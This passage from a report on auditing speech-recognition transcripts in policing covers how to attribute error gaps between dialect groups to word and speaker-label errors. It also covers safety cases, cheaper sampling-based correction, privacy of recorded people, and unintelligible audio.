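In an invented example, decisions based on the existing transcripts are wrong for 6% of group A and 14% of group B. The auditors correct the words and repeat the decisions, then correct the speaker labels as well.

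| Record used for the decision | Wrong for group A | Wrong for group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing transcript | 6% | 14% | 8 |
| Verified words | 5.5% | 10% | 4.5 |
| Verified words and speakers | 5% | 7% | 2 |

In this example, correcting the words reduces the gap by 3.5 points, and correcting the speaker labels reduces it by another 2.5. The remaining 2 points come from later stages, such as the summary, the review or the decision. A recogniser that got every word right but still confused the speakers would leave more than half of the gap.

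The share of the gap attributed to each kind of error can depend on which one the auditors correct first. Suppose they correct the speaker labels first and the gap falls only from 8 points to 7, because knowing who spoke helps little when the words are wrong. Correcting the words then reduces it from 7 to 2. In this order, speaker attribution accounts for 1 point and words for 5, although the two corrections together still remove 6.

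To deal with this, auditors can test four versions of each record: the original, one with verified words, one with verified speakers, and one with both. They should report the results for both orders of correction. If they need a single figure for each stage, they can average the two orders, which here gives 4.25 points for words and 1.75 for speakers. A large difference between the orders means that fixing one stage alone may achieve little.

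Small samples could make these figures too imprecise to rely on. If auditors used a separate set of 500 cases per group for each version, the 3.5-point effect of correcting the words would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Using the same cases in every version should reduce the margin, because differences between the cases would no longer add to it.

A verified transcript can also expose prejudice that an inaccurate one had hidden. If it restores "he done left" and a decision-maker then thinks less of the speaker, correcting the words could lead to more wrong decisions. The auditors should attribute that increase to the decision-maker's attitude towards the dialect, since the transcript is now accurate.

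The *Afrispeech-Dialog* comparison of summaries was a partial test of this kind, but it did not go on to measure decisions.

### From an audit to a safety case

Audit results are more useful if someone has decided in advance what they must show. Setting that requirement is one purpose of a safety case, the structured argument that the University of York's policy brief recommends for speech recognition in policing.

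Safety cases come from industries in which failures can kill. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator sets the goals, and the operator has to show how it will meet them. Under a British defence standard, the argument must cover a specific use of a system in a specific setting.

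A police force might claim, for example, that trained staff can safely use a named version of the software to draft transcripts of clear interviews at particular stations. The force would then need evidence for each part of the claim:

- the microphones capture suspects clearly enough;
- the software's rate of meaning-changing errors stays below a set limit for every local dialect group;
- reviewers remove enough of the remaining errors for each group;
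- staff can still play the recording when someone disputes a line.

Habli and colleagues, also at York, propose a structure that joins four arguments. The first covers ethics, including trade-offs between safety and values such as fairness. The second covers the whole system in which people use the AI. The third covers AI models built for a particular purpose, and the fourth covers general-purpose models. A police force could use the third argument for its speech recogniser and the fourth for a language model that writes summaries. The ethical argument would have to address cases where new software reduces errors for everyone but widens the relative gap between groups.

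The force would also have to keep the case up to date. If the supplier updates the recogniser, or the force starts using it in an area with a different dialect, the old evidence may no longer apply. The force should then repeat the relevant parts of the audit before relying on the same claim.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can turn into a bureaucratic exercise, a risk highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. They also report criticism that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation. An independent audit would make it harder for a safety case to be only a paper exercise, particularly if the force had to stop using the software when its error rate exceeded the limit.

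### Reducing the cost

Recording ten minutes of speech from each of 70 speakers, 35 per group, would produce 700 minutes of audio, enough to detect a gap of about ten points in WER. At the Metropolitan Police's figure of up to a day for 30 minutes, transcribing it all would take one typist up to about 23 working days. If two typists each transcribed all of it, their combined time would be up to about 47 days. A force could start with this comparison and run the more expensive replacement test only if it found a gap or a worrying number of serious errors.

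Auditors can also use a small human sample to correct counts from a much larger set of automatic transcripts. Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, tested this on police radio messages. For any word or event, the calculation is

corrected rate = software's rate in the large set + (human rate − software's rate in the sample)

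Suppose software finds complaints of rough treatment in 4% of group A's recordings and 6% of group B's. In a random sample from each group, the software's rates are again 4% and 6%, but human transcribers find complaints in 7% of both samples. The corrected rate is therefore 7% for each group, and the apparent difference came from the software. Auditors have to make the correction separately for each group, because a single correction for everyone would leave the false gap in place.

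Molloy and colleagues used 25,893 radio messages from Baltimore that people had already transcribed, and treated 20% of them as the human sample. The best recogniser had a word error rate of 48% and often missed words that matter to police, including the numbers in radio codes. For each police keyword, they checked whether a method's 95% confidence intervals contained the word's true frequency as often as they should. Combining the software with the human sample passed this check for 56.2% of keywords, compared with 43.0% for software alone and 27.2% for the human sample alone. In Chicago, the combined method passed for 47.3% of keywords, and the other two methods each passed for 35.6%.

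The method still failed for nearly half of the keywords in Baltimore and more than half in Chicago. The researchers did not test it on differences between dialects. It also corrects only totals, so if a person's complaint is missing from a transcript, someone would still need to listen to the recording.

### Protecting the people on the recordings

An audit lets more people listen to recordings of suspects, victims and patients, which raises concerns about consent. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) raises similar concerns about software that transcribes victims' calls and interviews. A distressed victim may not understand how the police could use the transcript, or know whether they can withdraw consent later. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried such a tool for calls and stopped using it.

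Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the organisation's secure computers and publishing only totals for groups large enough to protect individuals. They should replace names with codes after scoring, because removing names earlier would hide errors such as the invented "Ben". The codes should still show which words came from the same person, so auditors can calculate uncertainty correctly. They have to finish before the organisation deletes the audio.

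Labelling speakers by group raises another privacy problem. Mustafa and Husain's annotators did not guess anyone's race, ethnicity, gender or age. This avoided giving people labels they might reject, but the study therefore cannot show whether any of these groups got worse transcripts.

Asking people how they describe their own speech is usually better than guessing. Liang and Wassink did this in their survey, and most participants were willing to help improve speech recognition. But people under arrest may not feel free to refuse, so someone independent of the investigation should ask them, and their answers should stay out of the case file.

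Auditors can also avoid group labels by counting dialect features in the reference transcripts and the audio, as Koenecke and colleagues did for AAE. They can then test whether errors rise with the number of features per word. This test cannot replace all group comparisons, because a reviewer or judge may treat people differently for reasons unrelated to how many dialect features they use.

Grouping speakers by more than one category at once can reveal more, but it makes each group smaller. Herron and colleagues discuss a set of recordings in which WER was twice as high for men as for women. The men were also far more likely to be African American, so gender may not have explained the whole difference. Grouping the speakers by both race and gender would help separate the two effects, provided each group still had enough speakers.

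### When nobody can establish the words

Harrington told the House of Lords that some recordings are so poor that it is practically impossible to know what the speaker really said. Two transcribers may agree on a passage and both be wrong. Auditors should not treat a guess at such a passage as a reference transcript and calculate a precise WER from it.

Auditors can still report how much speech was unintelligible for each group. If 20% of speech by members of the public was unintelligible, compared with 2% for officers, the recordings cannot support an equal account of both sides. Dropping those passages would hide the problem and make the software look more accurate. Auditors should also look for places where the software produced fluent words that neither human transcriber could hear.

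To estimate how often the software is wrong in such conditions, auditors can ask volunteers who speak different dialects to act out street stops, and record them with the force's own body cameras at the usual distances and with real traffic noise. The volunteers should talk naturally from an outline and wear a second microphone close to the mouth, so that transcribers can make an accurate reference transcript. The auditors can then score the software's transcript of the body-camera recording against that reference. They can also have people transcribe the body-camera recording, to find out how much of the speech anyone could have recovered from it.
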